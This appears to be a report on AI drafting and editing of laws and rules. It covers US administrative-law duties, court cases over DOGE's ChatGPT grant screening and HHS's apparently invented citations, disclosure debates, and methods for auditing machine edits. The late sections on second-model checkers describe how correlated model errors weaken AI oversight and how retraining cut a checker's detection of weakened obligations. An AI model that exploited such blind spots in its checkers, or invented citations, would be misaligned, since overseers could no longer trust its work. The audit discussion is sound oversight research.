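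Models look much better at searching or translating the law than at rewriting it. Stanford's STARA, for example, found many provisions that earlier lists had missed. To test translation, Kordjamshidi and colleagues had models turn the facts of tax cases into a formal language, then let ordinary software apply rules that people had already coded. GPT-5's accuracy stayed at 95% in every version with changed numbers but had fallen to 73% when the model did all the reasoning itself.

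Spotting simple broken references is another good use, because software can check every citation in a code against a list of existing sections. Longer chains of references are harder to check. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) describes a system for checking Greek bills. The paper predicts that the system will miss circular references that run through two documents and will flag some standard phrases as vague, but it does not yet measure either problem.

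Direct comparisons with lawyers are rarer and go out of date quickly. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), Claude 3 and a human expert both drafted better consumer complaints than the other models. Evaluators still praised the human's strategy and attention to detail. Claude 3 is now several generations old, and drafting a complaint for one side is different from drafting a statute that has to work for everyone it covers.

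Prior and colleagues didn't ask lawyers to apply the same 908 amendments to the German statutes, so their experiment doesn't compare models with people. Careful lawyers with clean copies would almost certainly have matched more than half of the amendments. A tired official with a thousand sections to get through would do worse, and the commissioners of the 1870s changed the law by accident even after years of work. An agency deciding whether to use a model needs to know how many mistakes its own staff make on the same text, but few agencies have counted them.

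## Legal duties and limits when AI drafts a rule or bill

A mistake in an AI draft has no legal force until an agency or legislature adopts the draft. In the US, an agency has to justify a rule to a court if someone challenges it, so a careless AI draft can lead a court to strike down the whole rule. A legislature, by contrast, generally doesn't have to give reasons for a statute, and few rules limit who or what may write a bill.

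### What an agency owes the public

The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to publish its proposal, consider the comments and explain the final rule. Courts have added detail to each duty. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* explains that an agency has to disclose the "critical factual material" behind a proposal, including its data and assumptions. The agency also has to answer every significant comment. Orbea and Froude's *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI* summarizes the duty to give reasons as a duty to show one's work in a record that a court can check. An agency that revokes a rule must do all of this and also explain why it changed course, according to Open Banker's *AI for Federal Rulemaking*.

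Courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The usual test comes from *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision against an agency that had repealed a car safety requirement. The Court listed four kinds of error. Suppose an agency uses a model to help repeal a rule that makes landlords inspect gas heaters every year:

| Error under *State Farm* | How the repeal might commit it |
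| --- | --- |
| Relying on factors Congress did not intend | The statute is only about safety, but officials tell the model to delete whatever burdens landlords |
| Ignoring an important aspect of the problem | Nobody gives the model the accident reports or reads them |
| Giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence | The notice calls inspections useless, though the agency's data show that they find leaks |
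| Giving an explanation too implausible to reflect expertise or a difference of opinion | The notice assumes that rental homes no longer have gas heaters |

Lawyers can make all of these mistakes without AI. But the second mistake makes hidden policy changes especially vulnerable in court, because an agency that removes a duty by accident can't have weighed the effects of removing it.

### The case against rubber-stamping

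Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, consider a deliberately extreme case. A model picks a regulation to change, decides how to change it, writes the justification and answers the comments, while officials barely look at the result. Their main argument that this is unlawful has four steps:

1. The Act lets an agency adopt a rule only after "consideration of the relevant matter presented", and the Supreme Court requires the agency to examine the relevant data.
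2. This is a duty to reason through the problem, and publishing a document that contains reasons doesn't satisfy it.
3. An official who approves a model's choice and explanation without thinking about them hasn't reasoned through the problem.
4. The agency has therefore broken the law, even if the document reads well.

Most of the dispute is about the second step. The first is secure because it comes from the statute and settled case law. The third is hard to deny in extreme cases, although people will disagree about how much attention is enough in ordinary ones.

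The best support for the second step is a warning from the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" of comments may breach the duty to consider them. That suggests the court cares about what officials learned from the comments as well as what they published. But Ascher and Lewis concede that the limits of this principle are unclear, and an accurate AI summary might satisfy it.

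Second, Ascher and Lewis compare language models with the mathematical models that agencies have long used, for instance to forecast pollution. An agency that relies on a mathematical model must explain the model's assumptions and methodology and defend any part that a challenger disputes. They infer that an agency relying on a language model must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the outputs and why it trusts them.

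A court needs to know the method behind a pollution forecast because nobody can judge the forecast just by reading it. A legal argument doesn't need the same explanation, since a court can judge it from the text, even if a language model drafted it. But language models also produce findings that readers can't check from the text alone, such as that 3,000 edits leave the law unchanged or that 20,000 comments raise only six objections. An agency that relies on such a finding should have to explain why it is reliable, just as it would for a forecast.

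Ascher and Lewis also note that a court can disqualify an official with an "unalterably closed mind", a standard that, to their knowledge, nobody has ever met. They suggest that an agency could now prompt a model to be closed-minded. Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, gives the example of the instruction to "rebut and reject all critical comments". An employee given that order might develop doubts while writing the reply. This is the weakest of the arguments, because the official who signs the rule can still change course, though the agency would find it hard to explain such a prompt to a judge.

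Bridget Dooling, an Ohio State law professor, goes further and argues that AI-drafted justifications can't be lawful at all, partly because writing is a way of thinking, according to Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*. Many officials will have found a flaw in a policy while trying to defend it on paper. But Dooling's rule would also bar an AI draft that an official tested line by line and largely rewrote, even though that official has clearly done some thinking.

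### Do courts ask who wrote the reasons?

In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel reply that the Act doesn't prohibit computational tools. If the agency cites adequate evidence, answers the main comments and explains the final rule coherently, they think a court is unlikely to ask how it used AI. If the agency doesn't do these things, the court will strike the rule down whether or not the agency used AI. Courts normally presume that officials did their jobs properly and review only the agency's official record, so challengers rarely get to see how the agency drafted a rule.

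This is mostly a prediction about what courts will look into. It doesn't refute the claim that officials have a duty to deliberate, because an official can break a duty without getting caught. Jones and Ünel also make an exception when something outside the rule gives a court reason to suspect overreliance on AI. Released instructions like SweetREX's, which made deletion the default, could do that. Jones and Ünel add that learning about AI use might lead a judge who already doubted the agency's reasons to rule against it.

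A second reply is that agencies have always delegated. Agency heads don't usually draft their own rules, and contractors already read and summarize comments. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) compares models to junior employees, whose work can also be wrong and needs review. The comparison is useful, but if a model drafts a rule and nobody reads it closely, no one at the agency has worked through the problem, as a junior employee drafting it would have. The essay acknowledges this difference and says plans to automate most of a rulemaking deserve "extreme skepticism".

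The third reply is that the extreme case won't happen. DOGE's former general counsel has written that after using every available AI tool, agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do "substantial work". Ascher and Lewis quote this and agree that such involvement would change their analysis. But DOGE's own slides show that it planned for much less human work.

Ascher and Lewis probably have the better reading of the law for a rule that nobody at the agency considered. It is hard to say that an agency gave "consideration" when its officials considered nothing. But few challengers will be able to prove this, so an agency is more likely to lose because of a visible flaw in the rule.

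Jones and Ünel give advice that would help an agency under either view. If an agency asks a model for three possible standards, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and then chooses one, it can show that it considered alternatives, which the law requires anyway. This puts it in a stronger legal position than an agency that adopts the only standard the model proposed.

### The closest court rulings

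As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on whether a regulation is invalid because AI drafted it. Two decisions from 2026 come close, but both concern grants.

The first concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities, which canceled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million in April 2025. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two DOGE staffers fed grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" experience. It also flagged a documentary about a massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights.

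The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had only provided context for the decisions. The court disagreed, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". The year before, Government Executive (2025) reported that Dan Berkowitz, a former federal commodities regulator, expected challengers to ask how far an AI-assisted rule was really the agency's decision. The ruling partly answers that question.

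The ruling makes it harder for an agency to blame a model, but it doesn't establish a duty to deliberate. The plaintiffs had argued that canceling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was arbitrary. Judge McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, instead ruled for them on free speech and equal protection grounds, and because DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. The judge had emails, spreadsheets and testimony from the people involved, evidence that challengers to a regulation seldom get.

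In the second case, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote the conditions for its teen pregnancy prevention grants to favor abstinence. Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked the new policy in August 2026, granting part of the plaintiffs' request (*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reports that of seven articles HHS cited, two appeared to be invented and three were not in the journals named. The judge called citations like these "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

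The policy had problems besides the bad citations. The judge found it "likely arbitrary and capricious" and, in a passage quoted by Public Citizen, also faulted HHS for imposing "unexplained criteria" on everyone who receives the grants. The case fits Jones and Ünel's prediction well, because anyone could find the bad citations by looking them up, and they would have been just as bad if a person had invented them.

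### When a "technical" repeal turns out to be substantive

When an agency uses the good-cause exception or a direct final rule for a cleanup, it assumes the edits won't matter to anyone. If a model wrongly labels a substantive edit as technical, that assumption is false even if the agency honestly believed it.

Suppose an agency deletes 400 provisions that a model has called duplicates of a statute. One of them requires landlords to warn tenants before shutting off the gas, and the statute contains no such duty. What happens next depends on when somebody notices:

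- **Before a direct final rule takes effect.** A tenants' group objects, and the agency withdraws the rule or makes an ordinary proposal. This costs the agency a few months at most.
- **After the deletion takes effect.** A tenant who lost gas without warning sues. The agency has to defend its claim that comments were unnecessary, which is difficult once the tenant shows that the deletion removed a duty. The court can set the deletion aside, which normally brings the old rule back.
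- **After the agency has issued a replacement.** A court may dismiss the case because there is nothing left to fix, as one did with the Environmental Protection Agency's delayed deadlines for steel plants.

A well-drafted rule would let a court cancel one deletion and keep the other 399. Otherwise, one mistake could put the whole cleanup at risk, so it is in the agency's interest to label doubtful edits honestly.

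The usual remedy, cancelling the rule for everyone, is in dispute. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that the administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Administrative Procedure Act lets judges do this. If the Court decides it doesn't, the tenant who sued might get the warning requirement back while other tenants remain without it. This would matter most for obscure changes, because few of the people affected would sue.

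The White House has urged agencies to skip public comment when they repeal rules they consider unlawful, reasoning that no comment can make an unlawful rule lawful. That is persuasive if the Supreme Court has already struck down a nearly identical rule. In most cases, though, the dispute is over whether the statute allows the rule, and a commenter may know of a statute or decision that the agency missed. Using AI to check only whether a statute requires a rule could lead agencies to wrongly judge more rules unlawful, because a statute can allow a rule without requiring it.

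Procedural requirements also protect people who want less regulation. Law360's *5th Circ. Douses Biden-Era Gas Stove Efficiency Regs* reports that a federal appeals court faulted the Energy Department for not following proper rulemaking procedures when it set efficiency standards for stoves under President Biden. An administration that weakens these requirements to repeal rules faster makes it easier for the next administration to impose new ones.

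### Should agencies disclose how they used AI?

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if the public knew what an agency had done with AI. Ascher's group, Governing for Impact, tried simply asking. In a comment on a proposed federal employment rule, it sent the Office of Personnel Management a list of questions:

- Did the agency use AI on this rule, and for what?
- Which product did it use, and how did it choose and buy it?
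- What data had the developer trained the product on, and had anyone adapted it for the task?
- What prompts did staff enter, and what came back?
- How did staff use the outputs and check them?
- How did the agency protect private data?
- Did anyone outside the agency supply, modify or use AI for the rule?

The prompts, outputs and checks matter most for a cleanup. A prompt shows whether officials told the model to remove duplicates or to remove everything the statute doesn't require.

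Ascher argues that agencies must disclose this information because they have a duty to disclose critical factual material, but admits that the duty may not cover every use of AI. Requiring disclosure each time someone corrects spelling with a chatbot would be unreasonable. Ascher's more modest fallback is that an agency probably has to give a reasoned answer to a comment that makes legal and policy arguments for disclosure.

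The law professor Adam Crews warns that a lawsuit could backfire. The disclosure duty comes largely from a 1973 appeals court decision, *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus*, and today's judges pay closer attention to statutory text. A court asked to extend *Portland Cement* to AI might overturn it instead, and the public would then lose access to ordinary studies and data too. Crews would rather let agencies develop customs for using AI that courts could later support. That avoids the risk, but agencies could get used to disclosing very little in the meantime.

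In 2022, Congress required agencies to publish inventories of their current and planned uses of AI. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) counts 82 numbered items in the Environmental Protection Agency's 2025 inventory, not all of them public. Many cover mundane tasks such as scheduling. One is a pilot in which a regional office uses AI to summarize public comments and draft responses. The agency doesn't classify the pilot as high-impact because the AI isn't the "principal basis" for any decision.

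That classification is questionable, because failing to answer a significant comment can be enough for a court to strike down a rule. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also has an AI tool for comments, which sorts commenters by whether they support, oppose or are neutral about a proposed rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Sorting by opinion does little to help the agency answer the commenters' arguments.

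Inventories also list tools, so a reader usually can't tell from them whether AI helped write a particular rule. *Some First Principles* notes that the Treasury Department has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents. A landlord or a bank reading a Treasury rule would still need to know whether the department had used the tool on that rule. Dooling and Ascher report in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act* that the Department of Veterans Affairs implied in a final rule that it had used AI, but declined to explain how. HUD's inventory omits SweetREX, so outsiders may have to wait for Democracy Forward's records lawsuit to learn more.

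Sometimes the agency doesn't have the information either. In *FAR from the APA*, Goodwin and Salem argue that this is partly because of federal purchasing rules. Agencies buy most AI systems under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers commercial products and gives the government roughly the same terms as any other customer. Those terms rarely include details of how a developer trained a model. SweetREX, for example, runs mainly on Google's Gemini. If a model absorbed prejudices from its training data, an agency could unknowingly rely on a factor that Congress never allowed. Goodwin and Salem conclude that agencies generally can't buy a model this way and also comply with the Act.

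That conclusion is too strong. Courts don't ask what a human drafter has read, and a list of training data wouldn't show why a model marked a particular section for deletion. The prompts and outputs, which the agency already has or could keep, would be more informative. The argument is better when the worry is that a supplier has deliberately slanted its model.

Goodwin and Salem propose that agencies buy AI for rulemaking under Part 15, a slower procedure that lets them negotiate special terms. White House memos on buying AI have bound only the agencies, which then have to get suppliers to accept the terms in their contracts. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed terms that would bind suppliers directly. Technology companies objected that the proposed terms were vague and threatened their intellectual property.

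### Proposals to limit AI in rulemaking

Public Citizen opposes letting agencies use AI at any stage of rulemaking. Since agencies are using it anyway, Skerry sets out the group's minimum conditions. Agencies would have to label documents that AI wrote in whole or in part, test systems before using them, have people verify the results, and publish reports comparing AI with human alternatives. They would also have to consult unions and avoid systems with documented safety problems, such as xAI's Grok.

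Skerry argues that checking an AI-built record properly would probably take longer than having experts build it. That may be true of some tasks but is implausible for a list of broken cross-references. *Some First Principles* draws a more useful principle from the same concern, that an agency shouldn't use a model where checking the answer takes as much work as producing it. A lawyer can check whether a rule is consistent with one court decision, but checking a model's claim that it is consistent with every relevant decision means repeating most of the research.

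ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, is more optimistic about reviews of old rules. Skerry quotes its view that AI could help agencies find redundant rules, typographic errors and inaccurate cross-references "more efficiently, cost-effectively, and accurately". ACUS suggested that the government look into shared tools for this and recommended transparency, partly to make outside review easier. Agencies don't have to follow these recommendations.

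The bills in Congress would mostly expand the use of AI. The Modernizing Retrospective Regulatory Review Act, H.R. 67, would make AI part of the review of existing rules, let agency heads order a review of any regulation, and add AI as a tool for assessing mass comments. Public Citizen opposes the bill as one-sided because it encourages agencies to look for burdens to cut rather than protections to strengthen. Senator Husted's bill would apply Ohio's approach to federal regulations.

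### California's proposed constitutional amendment

The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to legislatures, so a limit on AI-written bills has to come from somewhere else. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026) reports that Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on December 7, 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. The amendment would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers and then voter approval.

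The amendment would let lawmakers use AI to research, compare and summarize laws, but a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decision-making in creating it. Krell did not explain who would decide whether that had happened, or how. Ryan Calo, a University of Washington law professor, told NPR that such a ban needs to be precise about what it forbids and who it applies to.

People arguably made every decision in Kingsland's data center ordinance, because the city manager chose the topic and the council voted for the text. But arguably nobody decided on its water fee, which the city's superintendent didn't recognize. A court applying Krell's standard to a similar California law would have to choose between these readings, with little guidance from the amendment as described.

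University of Pennsylvania professor Cary Coglianese worries that legislators who rely too much on AI will stop thinking problems through, but he also believes AI could reduce mistakes and human prejudice in lawmaking. Legal experts also told NPR that staff and lobbyists already write many bills. A legislator who introduces a lobbyist's text unread has given up as much judgment as one who does the same with a chatbot's text, but the amendment would apply only when a chatbot is used.

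Invalidating a law is also a drastic penalty. People may have relied on the law for years before a court learns how the legislature wrote it. Opponents of a statute would have a reason to search for old chat records, and legislators who now admit to using AI would have a strong reason to stop admitting it.

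## How to audit machine edits to law

An agency that discloses its use of AI still has to check whether the new text changes the law. Auditors can catch many of the changes and estimate how many they missed, but they can't prove that a long rewrite changes nothing. The steps below combine methods that legislatures, software testers and AI researchers already use separately. No published study seems to have tested all the steps together on a real legal cleanup, so their value for law is still partly a matter of judgment.

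| Step | Failure it addresses |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Freeze the old text | The model and the reviewers work from different versions |
| 2. Log the model, prompt and output | The instructions contain a policy choice that the approvers never see |
| 3. Make the redline with ordinary software | The model leaves some of its own edits off the list |
| 4. Require a source and a reason for every edit | The model makes edits that nobody asked for or can explain |
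| 5. Sort the edits by possible effect | A changed "or" gets lost among hundreds of commas |
| 6. Test the edits | Wording that looks equivalent gives a different result |
| 7. Have someone outside the project sign off | Editors approve their own misjudgments |
| 8. Keep the old text usable | A mistake survives all the other steps |

### Recording every edit

A person and a model can get different words from the same Word file. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) reports that, of 1,000 Word documents from public collections, about 7% contained hidden text and 12% contained text boxes, whose contents may never reach the model. An agency should therefore save the official text as a dated plain-text file and give that file to both the model and the reviewers.

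The log should include the full prompt, every file the model received, its complete output and any changes staff made afterwards. It should also include the date of each run, because providers update some models without renaming them, as Litvak points out in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026). The log is most useful when the edits correctly follow a flawed instruction, because a redline shows only the edits.

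A model shouldn't compile the list of its own changes, because models often miss deletions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with lines missing, and asked which lines were missing. The score combined how many missing lines a model found with how many of its answers were right. The best average was 71 out of 100, and no model scored above 40 on changes to computer code. Three models were also tested on finding inserted lines, and each scored at least 86. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may be especially likely to miss a single exception dropped from a long act.

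Newer models probably do better, but ordinary comparison software already lists every difference between two plain-text files. Models can use that list too. When Fu and colleagues marked where each line was missing, the models' scores rose by an average of 35.7%.

*SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* describes a workflow in which the tool produces a redline and lawyers then edit the documents. The redline may no longer match what the agency publishes, so the software has to make a new one from the final draft.

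Each difference then needs a source and a reason specific enough for someone to dispute. "Replaces 'inhabitant' with 'resident', which the courts treat as synonyms" is a better reason than "modernized wording", especially with a citation. If nobody can give a reason for an edit, the old words should go back in. An AI tool's flag offers little protection in court unless somebody has read the evidence and agrees that it supports the edit, though DOGE promised HUD in its slides that its tool's "evidence-backed flags protect you in court".

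### Sorting edits by possible effect

Reviewers can't give a thousand edits equal attention, and the length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Software can pull out edits that touch words such as "and", "or", "shall", "may", "unless" and "except", along with numbers, dates, defined terms and cross-references. A person then sorts all the edits, including those the software didn't pull out, into three groups:

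- **Clerical:** every reasonable reader already ignored the mistake.
- **Doubtful:** the edit might change a result, or it settles a question that the old text left open.
- **Substantive:** the edit changes the law, so it leaves the cleanup and goes through the ordinary procedure.

The health department's wider cross-reference in the ombudsman rule would have counted as at least doubtful. A model can suggest a group for each edit, but it shouldn't be able to label an edit clerical on its own, because reviewers may never look at that edit again.

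### Testing with sets of facts

Take an invented rule about rental deposits:

> Old: A landlord shall return the deposit within 30 days after the tenant leaves, unless the tenant owes rent.
>
> New: Landlords must return deposits within 30 days of the tenant's departure, unless the tenant owes them money.

The auditors write short sets of facts and ask independent readers whether the landlord broke the rule. One group applies the old text and another applies the new, and neither knows which version it has. The groups are separate because people who read both versions might be tempted to make their answers match.

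| Facts | Old text | New text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tenant owes nothing, and the landlord pays on day 31 | Breach | Breach |
| The tenant owes a month's rent, and the landlord keeps the deposit | No breach | No breach |
| The tenant owes $80 for a broken window, and the landlord keeps the deposit | Breach | No breach |
| The tenant moved out 31 days ago but kept the keys, and the landlord hasn't paid | Readers disagree | Readers disagree |

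The broken-window case shows a substantive change that an editor could easily miss. The keys case is reassuring because the readers disagree about both versions, so the rewrite seems to have kept the old ambiguity.

A lawyer has to examine each difference, since readers also make mistakes. The five law students who graded simplified insurance clauses rarely agreed, so one reader per version isn't enough. If three readers work through 20 cases for each of the two versions, they have to give 120 answers per section, which takes 10 hours at five minutes each. That is worth doing only for provisions where a mistake would cause serious harm.

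The most useful test cases are close to a boundary, such as payment on day 30 and on day 31. Past disputes and complaints supply facts that a drafter wouldn't think of. Some cases should test other rules that use the section's definitions.

Auditors can also compare how the law treats two similar people. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) gives the example of two taxpayers who differ only in that one is blind. The blind taxpayer should owe less, which auditors can know without calculating the exact tax. If the difference disappears under the new text, the editor has probably dropped an allowance.

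Even a good set of test cases leaves gaps. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested computer versions of US tax forms with 51 sample tax returns. For the 2024 forms, the returns reached 98.6% of the boxes but only 73.1% of the branches (the alternative routes through a calculation). The tests would have missed an error on any of the other branches.

### Having software find the cases

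If a rule works like a calculation, software can search for cases that people wouldn't think of, but someone first has to translate the rule into code. *Catala* (2021) introduced a programming language for this purpose, in which each legal paragraph has a matching piece of code, so a lawyer can check the two side by side. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the French public finance administration has used Catala for parts of its tax law. The Australian state of New South Wales translated a 2020 regulation on community gaming into code with a different, open-source tool.

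Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, built a program that searches Catala code for problems. They illustrate it with an income tax of 20%, reduced to 10% for households earning no more than $10,000 and to 15% for those with three or more children. The search works like this:

1. The program calculates the tax for one household, say with an income of $50,000 and no children, and records which conditions determined the result.
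2. It reverses one of those conditions, such as having fewer than three children, and asks a solver for a household that fits.
3. It repeats this until it has tried every feasible combination.

The search finds a household with three children and an income of $9,000. Both reduced rates apply, and the rules don't determine which one prevails.

For the French rules on housing benefit for renters, the program generated 186,390 test cases in under seven hours. It found one real conflict, which concerned people who share a rented bedroom with roommates. A researcher had already found it by hand, but officials considered the situation unlikely and never resolved the conflict. The program also caught all 20 faults that the researchers planted in a narrower version of the rules.

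To audit a rewrite of a law, someone would encode both versions and use software to look for a household that gets a different result under each. Han and colleagues did something similar for 50 randomly chosen boxes on tax forms, comparing code written by a model with a reference version. An AI agent proved that the two versions were equivalent for 43 boxes and found a counterexample for each of the other seven. Six counterexamples exposed errors in the model's code. The seventh exposed an error in the reference version, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000. A counterexample shows that two versions differ, but a person still has to work out which one is wrong.

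Models are making it much cheaper to translate law into code. GPT-6 completed 66% of tax returns correctly without writing code, even with web search. When it translated the 2025 forms into code, the code got 95% of the test returns right on the first attempt, and all of them after a round of testing and repair.

Open-ended terms are much harder to encode. Suppose an editor replaces "reasonable notice" with "adequate notice". Code can't determine whether three days' notice is reasonable, so the encoder turns each phrase into a yes-or-no question for a person to answer. If the encoder writes one question for both phrases, the software finds no difference, and if the encoder writes two, it finds a difference wherever the answers differ. The result therefore depends on whether the encoder already believed the phrases meant the same thing.

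Han and colleagues chose tax forms partly because statutes need much more interpretation than forms do. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a model encoded an article of the EU's data protection law. Some of its simplifications and additions changed the scope of key terms. The program that searches Catala code handles dates only partially, which is a serious gap for rules full of deadlines.

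The encoding can also be wrong. Two of the models that Vernie and Grabmair tested gave different answers on whether a gym's limit on its liability was unfair, only because one had misencoded a clear rule. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) points out that earlier projects mostly checked their encodings against calculators, existing government code or each other, rather than against records of real outcomes. An agency with a file of past decisions can first run its encoding of the old rule on those cases, and compare the old and new versions only if the code reproduces the decisions.

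### What a random sample can show

Case tests take too long to run on every section, so an agency may prefer to read a random sample. Suppose it wants to check DOGE's decisions on 1,083 HUD sections, the total Thubron reports, and its reviewers read 100 of them and find nothing wrong.

If *D* of the 1,083 sections are faulty, the probability that the sample contains none of them is

(983/1083) × (982/1082) × (981/1081) × …, with *D* factors.

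This is 5.2% for 30 faulty sections and 4.7% for 31. The agency can therefore rule out 31 or more faulty sections with 95% confidence, but up to 30 may remain.

| Sections read | Chance of including one planted change | Chance of including at least one of ten | Faulty sections that may remain after a clean sample (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9% | 62% | 30 |
| 300 | 28% | 96% | 9 |
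| 1,029 | 95% | Over 99% | 0 |

A sample of 100 sections is fairly good at detecting a careless model, which will probably make many mistakes. It is nearly useless against a lobbyist who gets one exception deleted, because the sample has a 91% chance of missing that deletion. To have a 95% chance of catching it, reviewers would have to read 1,029 sections, which is almost all of them.

These figures hold only if reviewers spot every fault in the sections they read. If they miss 30% of faults, the chance of catching the planted deletion falls from 9% to about 6%, and reading all 1,083 sections would raise it only to 70%.

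Sampling can measure an error rate, for example to help decide whether to reject a whole batch of edits, but it doesn't guard against a deliberate change. To catch deliberate changes, somebody has to review every edit, preferably somebody who would lose from a bad one. If the agency publishes the redline well before the decision, tenants' groups and trade associations can do some of the reviewing.

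### Using a second model as a checker

A second model can read every edit at little cost. *Better Call CLAUSE* provides the closest legal evidence on how well this works, though it tested models that are now old. In one set of contracts with planted discrepancies, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught about 90% of them, but only about half of its alarms were correct. A checker that flags nearly everything saves reviewers no work. GPT-4o-mini missed roughly half of the discrepancies, so reviewers who relied on it would be falsely reassured.

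In a newer test, Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran 11 AI systems on them. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. Using several models therefore helped a lot, but running the same model three times added nothing.

All 11 systems missed 7 in 100 of the errors. If they had missed errors independently, they would all have missed only about 1 in 6,500. This suggests that some errors are hard for every model to catch, so when several checkers agree that a text has no errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

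*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Using another company's model to check the edits may not do much to avoid these shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more overlap in errors among models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers and found about as much overlap between providers as within one.

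The number of errors an AI audit catches also depends heavily on the model and prompt. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. On the astrophysics papers, with the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3%. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies, but they generally caught a smaller share of the subtle errors than of the blatant ones, and human readers are also most likely to miss the subtle ones.

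Changing a checker can also make it worse at catching the edits that matter most. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) describes tests on farm machinery manuals in which some errors weakened an obligation, for example by changing "must" to "should". One method of further training cut the checker's detection of these errors in copied text from 94% to 26%. An agency should therefore repeat its tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

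### Checking for missing text

Deletions need a different kind of check, because a missing fact leaves no wrong sentence for a checker to point to. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had AI checkers score clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. When a note contained added or altered content, the checkers scored it below a correct version 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%.

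Rewording the question didn't solve the problem, but listing every fact the note should contain and then checking each one helped. One prompt that used this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with missing facts and wrongly flagged 6.2% of correct notes. For a statute, the list would cover every duty, condition and exception in the old section.

If 20 of the 1,083 HUD sections had lost an exception, then at those rates the checker would find about 7 of them and raise about 66 false alarms. It might do better with a redline, but reviewers would still have to read the deletions. People seem better suited to finding omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as they caught other errors.

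### Planting known changes to measure reviewers

Agencies don't have to rely on results from medicine or psychology. They can measure their own reviewers, human or machine, by planting changes in a copy of the rewrite:

1. Someone outside the review team makes 50 changes to the copy, such as turning "and" into "or", dropping an exception or shifting a deadline, and keeps a sealed list.
2. The reviewers check the copy without knowing where the changes are.
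3. The agency counts how many they found, and how often they flagged harmless edits.
4. It discards the copy, so that no planted change can reach the official text.

If the reviewers find 35 of the 50 planted changes, their detection rate is about 70%. If they also find 14 real faults, the best estimate is that the rewrite contains about 20 (14 divided by 0.7), 6 of them still undetected. With only 50 planted changes, the detection rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the estimate of 20 faults is rough.

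The estimate also assumes that the planted changes are as hard to find as the real ones. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models caught nearly everything, so he had to make the errors subtler, partly by deleting text. An agency could use real mistakes from earlier rewrites, such as the clause lost from the civil rights statute in 1874. It should disguise well-known examples, because a model may recognize them.

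### Do reviewers trust the machine too much?

People sometimes accept a computer's advice even when they have the information to see that it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people with a more favorable view of AI also corrected fewer. SweetREX's reviewers had to make the same kind of extra effort to keep a provision the tool had marked for deletion.

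Automation bias varies with the person and the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimated that members of the general public had an 18.2% chance of following wrong AI advice on an easy identification task, compared with 8.3% for West Point cadets. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs.

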